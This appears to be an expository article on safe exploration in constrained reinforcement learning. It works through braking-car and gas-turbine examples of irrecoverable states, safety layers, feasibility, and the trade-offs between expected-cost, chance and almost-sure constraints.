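# Safety over whole trajectories in constrained reinforcement learning, and why risk must be assigned before acting

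## Reinforcement learning, constraints and safe exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep within limits that its designers set, such as never driving a machine into a wall. These limits apply to the agent's whole trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions it passes through. An action can lead to a state that breaks no rule but leaves the agent with no way to avoid an accident later. Designers who want to prevent such accidents therefore need an estimate of the danger before the agent acts.

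### The decision problem

Most work in the field describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a reward, and transition probabilities. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A photograph of a moving car fails this condition because it does not show the car's speed.

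In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot has only two states, high battery and low battery. In either state, it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. When the battery is low, it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it completely, and someone then has to rescue the robot and recharge it, which gives a reward of −3.

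A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. An example is "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory $S_0, A_0, S_1, A_1, S_2, \ldots$, with a reward after each action. In some tasks, the trajectory is divided into episodes, which are separate runs that each end in a terminal state before the agent starts again. A game of chess is an episode, and checkmate is a terminal state. The can-collecting robot's task has no terminal state.

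The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The quantity it maximises is the expected value of the return, a sum of all later rewards in which distant ones count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.39 to the return. Discounting shrinks penalties in the same way. A rescue fifty steps from now, which carries a penalty of 3, lowers today's return by less than 0.02.

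A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r(s, a, s') + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\big]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a,s')$ is the expected reward for that transition.

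Sutton and Barto leave the robot's probabilities as letters, but some invented numbers show what the equation does. Suppose a completed search yields 2 cans on average and waiting yields 1. A search on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.8. A search on a low battery runs it flat with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves it low. The discount factor is 0.9. For a robot that always searches, the two Bellman equations are:

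$$v(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\,[\,0.8\,v(\text{high}) + 0.2\,v(\text{low})\,]$$

$$v(\text{low}) = 0.9\,[\,2 + 0.9\,v(\text{low})\,] + 0.1\,[\,-3 + 0.9\,v(\text{high})\,]$$

Solving them gives 17.6 for the high state and 16.2 for the low one. For a robot that searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one, the same method gives 16.9 and 15.3. Always searching has the higher return, so an agent that learns perfectly will adopt that policy and repeatedly run its battery flat. The designer could raise the penalty for a rescue, but it would have to exceed about 4.3 before recharging had the higher return, and that threshold changes whenever any of the other numbers does.

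### Exploration

Those calculations assumed the probabilities were known. An agent that starts without them has to learn them by trying actions, which creates a conflict that Sutton and Barto treat as distinctive of reinforcement learning. The agent should exploit the actions that have worked so far to earn reward, but it also has to explore actions that look worse or that it has never tried, because some of them may be better.

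An agent that always exploits, taking the action with the highest estimated value, does badly. Sutton and Barto tested this approach on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each a repeated choice among ten actions with noisy rewards, for 1,000 steps each. The agent settled at a reward of about 1 per step, where about 1.55 was possible, and found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action happened to be poor, and the agent never returned to that action.

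The simplest remedy is ε-greedy choice. On each step, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, and otherwise picks at random from all the actions, whatever their estimates. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent in the same test usually found the best action and did better in the long run. The agent is also guaranteed to try every action infinitely often as the number of steps grows without limit, so each estimate converges to the true value.

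That guarantee is harmless in a video game, where the worst outcome is a lost life and a restart. On a machine that can break, it makes breakage almost certain. Suppose that one of ten actions wrecks the machine. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent picks that action at random on one step in a hundred, on average. The probability of this happening at least once is 63 percent within 100 steps and more than 99 percent within 500. A low estimate for the wrecking action gives no protection, because the random draw ignores the estimates. An agent that learns only from its own experience also has to wreck the machine once before it has any evidence that the action is bad.

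This relies on an assumption called ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy eventually leads to any other. The can-collecting robot satisfies the assumption because someone always rescues it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that conventional algorithms depend on ergodicity, and that it fails in many practical applications because an agent cannot recover by itself from a catastrophic action. They cite a 2012 algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel that drops the assumption and instead requires the agent to be able to return to its safe starting state.

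### Learning with a model and without one

How much an agent can find out before acting depends on whether it has a model of its environment. A model is anything that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action, such as the robot's table of probabilities. Before moving, an agent with this table can calculate the values above and see that searching on a low battery has a one-in-ten chance of draining it completely. Methods that plan this way are called model-based.

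Model-free methods skip the prediction of states and learn values or policies directly by trial and error. After each step the agent compares its old estimate of a state's value with what it has just observed, and moves the estimate part of the way:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \eta\,\big[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,\big]$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves. Every term in the square brackets except the old estimate $V(S_t)$ depends on a reward or a next state that the agent sees only after acting. A model-free agent can still consult its estimates before its next action, and they may be very good after long experience. But the agent has to act to gain that experience, and in a dangerous task that experience includes accidents.

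A model of the environment does not remove the problem of safe exploration, because somebody has to supply the model. Designers can write one for a board game or for a simple machine whose physics they understand. Otherwise the agent has to learn the model from data, and collecting that data is itself exploration. A learned model is also least reliable in situations the agent has never visited, which for a cautious agent include most of the dangerous ones.

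Simulators partly solve this problem. Sutton and Barto observe that in most applications of their time the agent learned from simulated experience, where mistakes do no damage and data are easy to generate. They add that real conditions are often hard to simulate accurately enough for the resulting policy to work well and safely, especially when the outcome depends on how people behave, as in healthcare and transport.

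### Adding a safety requirement

The robot's flat battery showed the weakness of relying on a penalty: the agent trades accidents against cans at whatever rate the designer happened to set. Constrained reinforcement learning takes the safety requirement out of that trade. Wachi and colleagues write the general problem as

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi}(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\mathcal{C}}(\pi) \le 0$$

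The first part is the usual objective, the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the starting state comes from the distribution $\rho$. The function $f_{\mathcal{C}}$ measures how far the policy exceeds the safety limit, so the policy meets the limit when the value is zero or below. The agent looks for the highest return only among policies that meet the limit.

For the robot, let $f_{\mathcal{C}}$ be the probability that the battery ever runs flat, with a limit of zero. This rules out every policy that searches on a low battery. The best remaining policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Starting from a full charge, its return is 16.9, about 0.7 less than the 17.6 possible without the constraint. The designer did not have to guess a penalty to enforce the limit. Wachi and colleagues review seven common choices of $f_{\mathcal{C}}$, which differ in whether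 the limit applies to an average, to the probability of an accident or to every step.

The formula describes the policy that the agent should end up with, but not how the agent should behave while learning it. An agent can break the limits hundreds of times in training and still arrive at a policy that respects them all. Whether that matters depends on where the training takes place. In a simulator the violations use up computing time, but on a hospital ward they would be unacceptable, however good the final policy.

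The literature has long recognised both requirements, though often under one name. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as covering safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which includes methods that address only one of the two phases. The survey divides methods into those that change the objective, by adding a safety factor to the usual return, and those that guide exploration with outside knowledge or a measure of risk. A new objective helps only as far as the agent has learned what it implies, so on its own it gives weak protection early in learning. Some researchers therefore also impose the constraint on every step of learning. Wachi and colleagues cite planetary exploration and medical treatment as applications that motivate this stricter requirement.

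Designers can switch off random exploration once training ends, which makes the finished policy more predictable than the agent was during training. An agent that keeps learning after deployment never reaches that point, so for as long as it operates, it has to meet the stricter requirement of staying safe while it learns.

### Safe exploration as a named problem in AI safety

The phrase "safe exploration" is older than today's field of AI safety. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández asked how an agent can avoid, or at least minimise, the damage its exploration causes. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, starts from a robust but mediocre behaviour and improves it safely. They evaluated it on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and a business management task.

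What brought the problem to a wider audience was a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out to describe accidents in machine learning, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour, in terms that engineers could experiment on straight away. They named five problems:

- avoiding negative side effects;
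- avoiding reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose;
- scalable oversight, for cases where checking the agent's behaviour often is too expensive;
- safe exploration;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning conditions unlike those of training.

Safe exploration can be a problem even when the designer has specified the right objective. For example, a cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

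Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems they discussed, but questioned whether existing solutions would scale. They noted that a bad action in an Atari game lowers the score, while a robot helicopter can crash, and that ε-greedy exploration does not distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones. They thought more sophisticated exploration could be even worse, because an agent that follows a bad plan consistently over many steps may do more harm than one that makes isolated random moves.

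Practitioners at the time often hard-coded safeguards against this. A programmer might give the helicopter a fixed rule that overrides the learned policy near the ground and makes it climb. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. They doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid, where there are too many possible failures to list.

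"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that it should often be possible to predict which actions are dangerous with little prior knowledge. Somebody who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little knowledge to see which is safer. Several of the research directions that the paper lists try to give agents similar foresight. If designers know that part of the state space is safe, the agent can explore freely inside it. If they also have a model, the agent can predict whether an action would take it outside. If they have a policy that they trust, the agent can restrict itself to actions from which that policy could still recover. The agent could also ask people to approve its actions, although they may be too slow to judge each one, and the agent would need to recognise which ones to ask about.

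All of these checks must be complete while the agent can still choose another action. Ordinary learning, by contrast, starts from an outcome and adjusts the estimates for the actions that led to it, a task known as credit assignment. An agent that must avoid an accident cannot wait for that evidence, so it must assess an action's risk before taking it.

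## Why a safe next state does not make an action safe

An action can make a later accident unavoidable even when the next state is not itself a violation, meaning a state that the designer has declared forbidden. A one-step check would allow such an action because it predicts only the next state and tests whether that state is a violation. This is the obvious way to assess an action in advance, and it takes little computation because the prediction is short.

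### A car approaching a wall

A car drives towards a wall along a row of cells. Its state is a pair $(d, v)$, where $d$ is the number of cells before the wall and $v$ is the speed in cells per step. On each step the driver changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, but the speed can't go below 0. The car then moves forward at its new speed, so $d$ falls by that amount. The only violation is hitting the wall, which happens if $d$ drops below 0.

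Suppose the car is at (9, 3) and the driver accelerates. The speed rises to 4 and the car arrives at (5, 4), five cells from the wall. It has broken no rule, so the one-step check allows the action. From there the driver brakes as hard as possible:

| Step | Action | State afterwards | Actions the one-step check allows next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accelerate | (5, 4) | all three |
| 2 | brake | (2, 3) | brake |
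| 3 | brake | (0, 2) | none |
| 4 | brake | crash | |

At (5, 4) the check would let the driver accelerate again, which puts the car at the wall with a speed of 5. It doesn't reject every action until (0, 2), two steps after it became impossible for the car to stop in time.

A short calculation shows where that last chance lies. A car at speed $v$ that brakes on every step moves $v-1$ cells, then $v-2$, and so on until it stops. The total is

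$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \cdots + 1 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

If $d$ is at least this large, the car stops in time and can stand still for ever. If $d$ is smaller, braking fails, and so does everything else, because constant braking gives the lowest possible speed on every step and any other choice covers at least as much ground. The car can therefore avoid the wall exactly when

$$d \ge \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

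The car needs 6 cells to stop from speed 4, and at (5, 4) it has only 5. If the driver had accelerated from (10, 3) instead, the car would have reached (6, 4) and could have stopped right at the wall. The stretch in which the car has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid it grows quickly with speed, from 0 cells at speed 1 to 6 at speed 4 and 45 at speed 10.

Real cars follow nearly the same rule, since stopping distance grows with the square of speed. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) describes a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. If it brakes at 8 m/s², that car needs about 31 metres to stop.

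*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) compares five training methods on a continuous version of the braking task, using the same 15 starting states. Three established methods, which limit the expected total cost of violations, produced policies that broke the stopping condition from at least one of those states. CPO stayed safe from all 15, but its driving cost was on average 39 percent above the optimum. The paper's proposed method also stayed safe from all 15, at about 1 percent above the optimum. The test is small, but two policies stayed safe from every starting state, so the failures came from the other policies rather than from starting states where a violation was unavoidable.

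### Irrecoverable states

The state (5, 4) is permitted but irrecoverable, which means that no policy can guarantee that the agent avoids a violation from there. The recoverable set consists of the states from which some policy avoids violations forever. In the braking example, the rule above describes this set exactly.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, define an irrecoverable state as one that is not itself unsafe but leads to an unsafe state whatever sequence of actions follows. They expect an engineer to list only the violations, because listing irrecoverable states would require knowing how the system behaves. As *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out, the violations and the system's dynamics together determine which of the remaining states are irrecoverable. The same paper calls a state $k$-irrecoverable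 if a violation must follow within $k$ steps whatever the agent does. By this definition, (5, 4) is 3-irrecoverable. Thomas and colleagues assume that one such limit covers every irrecoverable state, which makes a limited look-ahead useful.

The definition by Thomas and colleagues suits a deterministic system, in which each action has one possible result. When results are partly random, a violation that no policy can rule out may still be unlikely. If a car must brake to avoid a crash and its brakes fail once in a thousand attempts, it will probably avoid the crash, but no policy can guarantee it. Thomas and colleagues sketch a graded version for such systems, in which a state is $p$-irrecoverable if even the best policy leaves a probability of at least $p$ of reaching an unsafe state.

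An older classification takes the strict view and requires a guarantee. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues proposed it in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to let a learning agent experiment on industrial plants without damaging them. They call a transition (one step from a state to the next) fatal if its reward falls below a safety threshold, and they define all their other classes from that one. The table applies these classes to the braking example, assuming that a crash earns a reward below the threshold.

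| Class | Which states | Which actions | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | (only transitions and actions can be fatal) | those that can cause a fatal transition | braking at (0, 2) |
| Supercritical | those from which no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens | those that can lead to a supercritical state | the state (5, 4); accelerating at (9, 3) |
| Critical | those that are not supercritical but offer at least one fatal or supercritical action | those that are neither fatal nor supercritical but can lead to a critical state | the state (9, 3); keeping speed at (9, 3) |
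| Safe | all the rest | all the rest | the state (7, 2); braking at (9, 3) |

Later work calls supercritical states irrecoverable. Critical states are a warning zone between supercritical and safe states, where the agent can still avoid damage but one wrong action is enough to lose that ability. In a safe state, the agent can take any available action once and still recover.

Hans and colleagues also define a safe policy as one that, from every critical state, returns the system to a safe state within a finite number of steps. This is stricter than requiring the policy to avoid damage, and no policy for the braking car satisfies it. A car parked at (0, 0) is in a critical state because it would crash if the driver accelerated, and it can't return to a safe state because it has no reverse gear. The stricter definition makes sense for a power plant, which has to keep running after an experiment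 goes badly.

### BurnSim, a simulated gas turbine

Hans and colleagues, who worked at Siemens, tested their ideas on a simplified turbine called BurnSim. An operator wants the turbine to produce as much power as possible, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming can damage the machine. The state consists of the fuel level $f$, between 0 and 1, and the humming $h$. On each step the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05, within limits that stop it at 0.95 in the case below. The humming and the reward then follow from the new fuel level:

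$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right)$$

$$r_t = 4 f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2$$

A reward below −1 counts as fatal.

A turbine that reaches a fuel level of 0.95 and a humming of 4 earns a reward of about 3.0 for that step, far above the threshold and not much below the 3.6 that the same fuel level earns with almost no humming. On the next step, lowering the fuel gives a humming of 7.2 and a reward of 1.27, while keeping it the same gives a humming of 7.6 and a reward of 1.41. Neither is fatal, so a one-step check allows both. But on the step after that, the best reward available from either state is −2.94, so every choice of actions is fatal within two steps.

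The reason is that the first equation multiplies the humming by $2f$ on every step, so the humming grows whenever the fuel is above 0.5. Even if the agent lowers the fuel on every step, it needs nine steps to get from 0.95 to 0.5, and the humming grows more than seventeenfold on the way. As with speed in the car example, the agent can reduce the fuel only a little at a time, and the damage builds up meanwhile. Working the equations backwards shows that, at a fuel level of 0.95, the reward stays above −1 for any humming up to about 10.9, but the agent can avoid a fatal transition only if the humming is about 0.4 or less.

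To explore without reaching such states, Hans and colleagues gave the agent a backup policy, which brings the turbine back to states already known to be safe, and a safety function. The safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a given action and then handed control to the backup policy. One version of the backup policy was a fixed rule that raised the fuel at levels up to 0.4 and lowered it above that. The other was learned from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher, using an altered Bellman equation:

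$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[\, R(s,a,s'),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a') \,\right]$$

Instead of adding up rewards like the ordinary equation, this one keeps only the worst reward still to come, assuming the agent acts to make that worst reward as high as possible. A good reward now, such as the 3.0, therefore cannot make up for a fatal one later, as it would in a sum.

The agent explored in both versions without a fatal transition and covered large parts of the state space, though less with the learned backup policy. The teacher had provided little data, so that policy was less safe than it could have been and the agent gave up on some harmless actions too early. Still, a neural network trained on the collected data reached an average reward of 1.166 in both cases, equal to the optimal policy's. But BurnSim is deterministic and has only two state variables. Hans and colleagues left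 high-dimensional problems and errors in the safety function for later work.

### Correcting one action at a time

Ten years later, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) returned to the one-step check in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* and made it work well on some tasks. They had in mind systems such as data-centre cooling, where temperatures must stay below a limit at all times, including while the agent learns. They put a safety layer between the policy and the machine. The layer predicts the effect of each proposed action on a measured quantity, such as a temperature, and alters the action if the prediction exceeds the limit.

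The prediction is linear in the action:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

Here $c(s)$ is the measured quantity now, $c(s')$ is its value after the action $a$, and $g(s)$ is a small neural network's estimate of how strongly each part of the action affects it. The layer then looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal $\mu(s)$ whose predicted result stays within the limit $C$. When at most one limit matters at a time, the answer is a simple formula:

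$$a^* = \mu(s) - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)^{\top}\mu(s) + c(s) - C}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose a server hall is at 24 degrees with a limit of 25, and each unit of extra computing load warms it by 2 degrees. The policy proposes 0.8 units, which would bring the hall to 25.6 degrees. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.15$ and reduces the load to 0.5 units, bringing the hall to exactly 25. If the policy had proposed 0.4 units, $\lambda$ would be 0 and the layer would change nothing.

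Dalal and colleagues trained the network $g$ on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks. In two tasks, the agent sets a ball's velocity to move it towards a target inside a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it fires thrusters to steer a spaceship between walls. The researchers compared the safety layer with the same learning algorithm on its own and with a version that penalised the agent for coming near a boundary. The agent with the layer never broke a limit in any of ten training runs on any task, while the penalised agent kept breaking limits, whichever of six distances from the boundary triggered the penalty. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target reliably.

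These results do not cover the data used to train $g$, because the random episodes in the simulator could end in a violation. They also depended on a margin. The layer began correcting the ball once it came within 0.1 of the edge of a region 1 unit wide, and it kept the spaceship 0.05 away from each wall. Dalal and colleagues explain that the margin leaves room for evasive action when objects have inertia. They also say that correcting a single action cannot ensure safety in every system, and they restrict their claim to physical systems whose actions have fairly short-term effects.

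The linear model is weakest where momentum matters. When the spaceship fires no thrusters, $a$ is zero and the formula predicts that the distance to the wall will stay the same, even if the ship is drifting towards it. The ball tasks don't have this problem because the action is the velocity.

A perfect prediction would not solve the problem either. If the action is the braking car's new speed, the distance after the step is exactly $d$ minus that speed. At (9, 3) the policy proposes a speed of 4, and the layer correctly predicts a distance of 5 and leaves the action unchanged. At (0, 2) the formula returns a speed of 0, but the brakes can only bring the speed down to 1. Dalal and colleagues assume in their proof that an action satisfying the limits exists, which is false for the car at (0, 2).

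A wide enough margin would prevent this. If the car never exceeds speed $V$ and brakes fully whenever no action passes the check, a forbidden zone of $V(V-1)/2$ cells in front of the wall is enough. But a fixed margin has to be wide enough for the car's top speed. With a top speed of 10, the zone is 45 cells deep, and it keeps the car out even at speed 1, when the car could safely drive right up to the wall.

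### When checking one step is enough

A one-step check keeps the agent safe forever if every permitted state has at least one action that leads to another permitted state. This follows by induction, because an agent that starts in a permitted state can always move to another one, where the same condition holds. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) explicitly assume this condition in *Learning to be Safe*. Luo and Ma (2021) do not assume it in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, because they consider irrecoverable states a major difficulty of the field.

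Whether the condition holds depends on the machine. A car that could choose any speed would satisfy it, since it could always choose 0 and stay where it is. The braking car fails it at (0, 2). The failure also affects states well before (0, 2), because the check does not steer the agent away from that state. For example, the check allows a car standing still three cells from the wall to accelerate to (2, 1) and then to (0, 2), and the car crashes one step later.

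*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of this problem. A state is initially feasible if the agent can satisfy the check now. It is endlessly feasible if the agent will always be able to satisfy the check, whichever allowed actions it takes. If the two sets of states are the same, passing the check now ensures that the agent can pass it later. For the car and the check $d \ge 0$, the sets differ greatly. For example, the state (9, 3) is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible.

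The remedy is to change the set of states that the check uses. Let it allow an action only if the next state satisfies $d \ge v(v-1)/2$. At (9, 3), accelerating leads to (5, 4), where 5 is less than 6, so the check rejects it. Keeping speed leads to (6, 3) and braking to (7, 2), and both pass. The car can never run out of allowed actions, because braking always keeps it inside the set. If $d \ge v(v-1)/2$ before the driver brakes, then afterwards the distance is

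$$d - (v-1) \ \ge\ \frac{v(v-1)}{2} - (v-1) \ =\ \frac{(v-1)(v-2)}{2}$$

which is exactly what the lower speed requires. A car that is already standing still simply stays put. The new check still predicts a single step. The information about later steps is contained in the set.

The set can be smaller than the largest possible one and still keep the car safe. A check that allowed only speeds of 0 and 1 would work, since a car at speed 1 can always stop without moving another cell, but the car would move slowly. Yang and colleagues describe how a check that is too strict keeps the agent out of states it could have used safely, while one that is too lax can let the agent act too aggressively at first and later leave it with no allowed action.

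Luo and Ma built an algorithm on this principle. It learns a set of states that a known safeguard policy never leaves. At each step, it samples several exploratory actions and takes one whose predicted result stays inside the set. If none does, the safeguard policy acts. Because the model of the dynamics is also learned, it predicts a range of possible next states, and the algorithm should accept an action only if the whole range lies inside the set. In simulated tasks with two to four state variables, the agent learned without any violations. Earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories on one of the simplest tasks, balancing a pendulum. Luo and Ma do not claim a formal guarantee, because the neural networks in their method allow no worst-case proof.

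A line of algebra was enough to find the recoverable set for the braking car. Most real systems are more complex, and finding their recoverable sets requires numerical reachability analysis or learning.

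## What it means for a whole trajectory to be safe

The braking car either can stop in time or cannot, because each of its actions has exactly one result. Suppose instead that each attempt to brake has a 1 percent chance of failing, which leaves the speed unchanged for that step. From (6, 4), where six cells were just enough, four attempts in a row now have to succeed, so the car crashes with probability 3.9 percent. Starting to brake at (10, 4) cuts the probability to 0.06 percent, but no distance brings it to zero. A designer who lets this car move has to decide how much risk is acceptable over the whole trajectory. The designer can write that decision down in several ways, which allow different policies.

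### Four requirements

Let $c(s,a)$ be a cost between 0 and 1. In the simplest case it is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. An episode runs from step 0 to step $H$, and $\xi$ is the limit the designer sets.

An expected-cost limit applies to the total cost, averaged over many trajectories:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma_c^h\, c(s_h,a_h)\right]\le \xi$$

A decision problem with a limit of this kind is called a constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Altman. Wachi and colleagues say it is popular because the total cost has the same form as the return, so the same methods can estimate both.

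A chance constraint limits the probability that a trajectory contains any violation at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\,s_h\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for some } h\,\right]\le \xi$$

A step-wise limit applies to each step separately. If the cost is 1 for a violation, the left-hand side is the probability of a violation at step $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c(s_h,a_h)\right]\le \xi_h\quad\text{for every } h$$

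An almost-sure constraint has to hold with probability one:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[c(s_h,a_h)\le \xi\right]=1\quad\text{for every } h$$

Under an almost-sure constraint, good outcomes cannot make up for bad ones. Suppose a server hall is equally likely to be at 20 or 30 degrees. Its expected temperature is 25, so it meets a step-wise limit of 25 degrees on the expected temperature, but it violates the almost-sure version because it is at 30 degrees half the time. Designers can also place an almost-sure limit on the total cost of a trajectory.

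The car with unreliable brakes can avoid a crash almost surely only by never moving. Even at (100, 1), where it would crash only if the brakes failed 101 times in a row, the probability of a crash is above zero. Designers who want an almost-sure guarantee therefore have to assume a limit on what can go wrong, such as that the brakes never fail twice in a row.

If the designer tolerates no violations and sets every limit to zero, the four requirements coincide, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. They differ once the designer accepts some risk. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the expected number of violations, without discounting, also limits the probability of any violation:

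$$\mathbb{P}_\pi[\text{any violation}]\ \le\ \sum_{h}\mathbb{P}_\pi[\text{violation at step } h]\ =\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of violations}]$$

The first step is Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. A bound on the sum of the violation probabilities therefore also bounds the probability that a trajectory contains any violation. The converse is false, because a trajectory with many violations counts once toward that probability but many times toward the sum. If a violation ends the trajectory, as a crash does, the two quantities are equal.

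This link no longer holds when costs are discounted. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 has an expected discounted cost of 0.0066, which satisfies a limit of 0.01.

### Equal averages, different risks

A machine that runs for 100 steps could follow one of three policies. Under the "spread" policy, every trajectory contains exactly one violation, at a random step. Under the "independent" policy, each step has a 1 percent chance of a violation, whatever happened before. Under the "clustered" policy, 99 out of 100 trajectories contain no violation, and the remaining one has a violation on every step.

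| | Spread | Independent | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of violations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk at each step | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Probability of any violation | 100% | 63% | 1% |
| Probability of more than one | 0% | 26% | 1% |
| Average number of violations beyond the first | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

An expected-cost limit cannot distinguish these policies, and neither can a step-wise limit. A chance constraint favours the clustered policy, which makes sense if a single violation ruins the mission. For a machine that survives one overheating but not a hundred in a row, the spread policy is the safest. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, also consider a limit on the average amount by which a trajectory's total cost $D$ exceeds an allowance $c_{\max}$:

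$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\max(0,\ D-c_{\max})\right]\le\beta$$

The last row of the table shows this measure with an allowance of one violation. It is related to conditional value at risk, which financiers use to describe how bad the worst outcomes are.

A per-step limit also doesn't account for how long the agent runs. If each step carries a 1 percent risk, at least one violation is almost certain within 500 steps. To keep the total risk at 1 percent over 500 steps, the designer could allow only about 0.002 percent per step, or one violation in 50,000 steps. If the agent never stops, any constant risk above zero makes a violation certain eventually.

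### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues developed the standard method for expected-cost limits in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO for short. The policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. The agent collects trajectories with its current policy $\pi_k$ and then looks for better parameters close to the current ones. It stays close because its data come from the current policy. As *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) explains, finding out exactly which other policies meet the limit would require precise evaluation of policies that the agent has not yet run. Each update solves an approximate problem:

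$$\max_{\theta}\ g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le\xi,\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}F(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta$$

Here $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the current policy's expected cost, and $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the return and the cost. The last condition defines a trust region, which limits how much the policy's action probabilities can change in one update. It uses the matrix $F$ to approximate that change.

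Suppose the current policy averages 0.8 violations per trajectory, the limit is 1, and a linear estimate adds 0.1 violations for each unit of change in one parameter. The linear condition then allows a change of 2 units. But if the true average also rises by 0.02 times the square of the change, the new policy averages 1.08 violations and breaks the limit. A trust region of half a unit would keep this error to 0.005 violations.

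The theory behind CPO describes an exact update that improves the return and satisfies the limit. The practical algorithm approximates this update, and Achiam, Held and colleagues claim only that their trained policies approximately satisfied the constraints. Wachi and colleagues accordingly list no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO during or after training. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) addresses another weakness of earlier methods, whose update problems may have no solution. Its algorithm first improves the return, then moves the policy to the nearest one that meets the approximate limit.

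Even an exact algorithm would control only the average, so with a limit of one expected violation, it would accept all three policies in the table.

### Dividing a risk budget over the steps

A chance constraint is harder to handle than an average because it depends on all the steps jointly. Control engineers often simplify it by risk allocation, an idea that *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits to Ono and Williams (2008). Before execution, the planner divides the risk budget $\Delta$, which is the total probability of violation that the designer allows, into a share $\delta_h$ for each step:

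$$\mathbb{P}[\text{violation at step } h]\le\delta_h,\qquad \sum_h\delta_h\le\Delta$$

By Boole's inequality, a plan that keeps to every share also keeps to the total, whether or not the risks are independent.

Equal shares are the simplest choice. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) uses them for one part of its budget because they keep the optimisation problem smaller, although they are more cautious than optimised shares. Equal shares can waste much of the budget, because a dangerous step has to stay within its share even when easy steps leave most of theirs unused.

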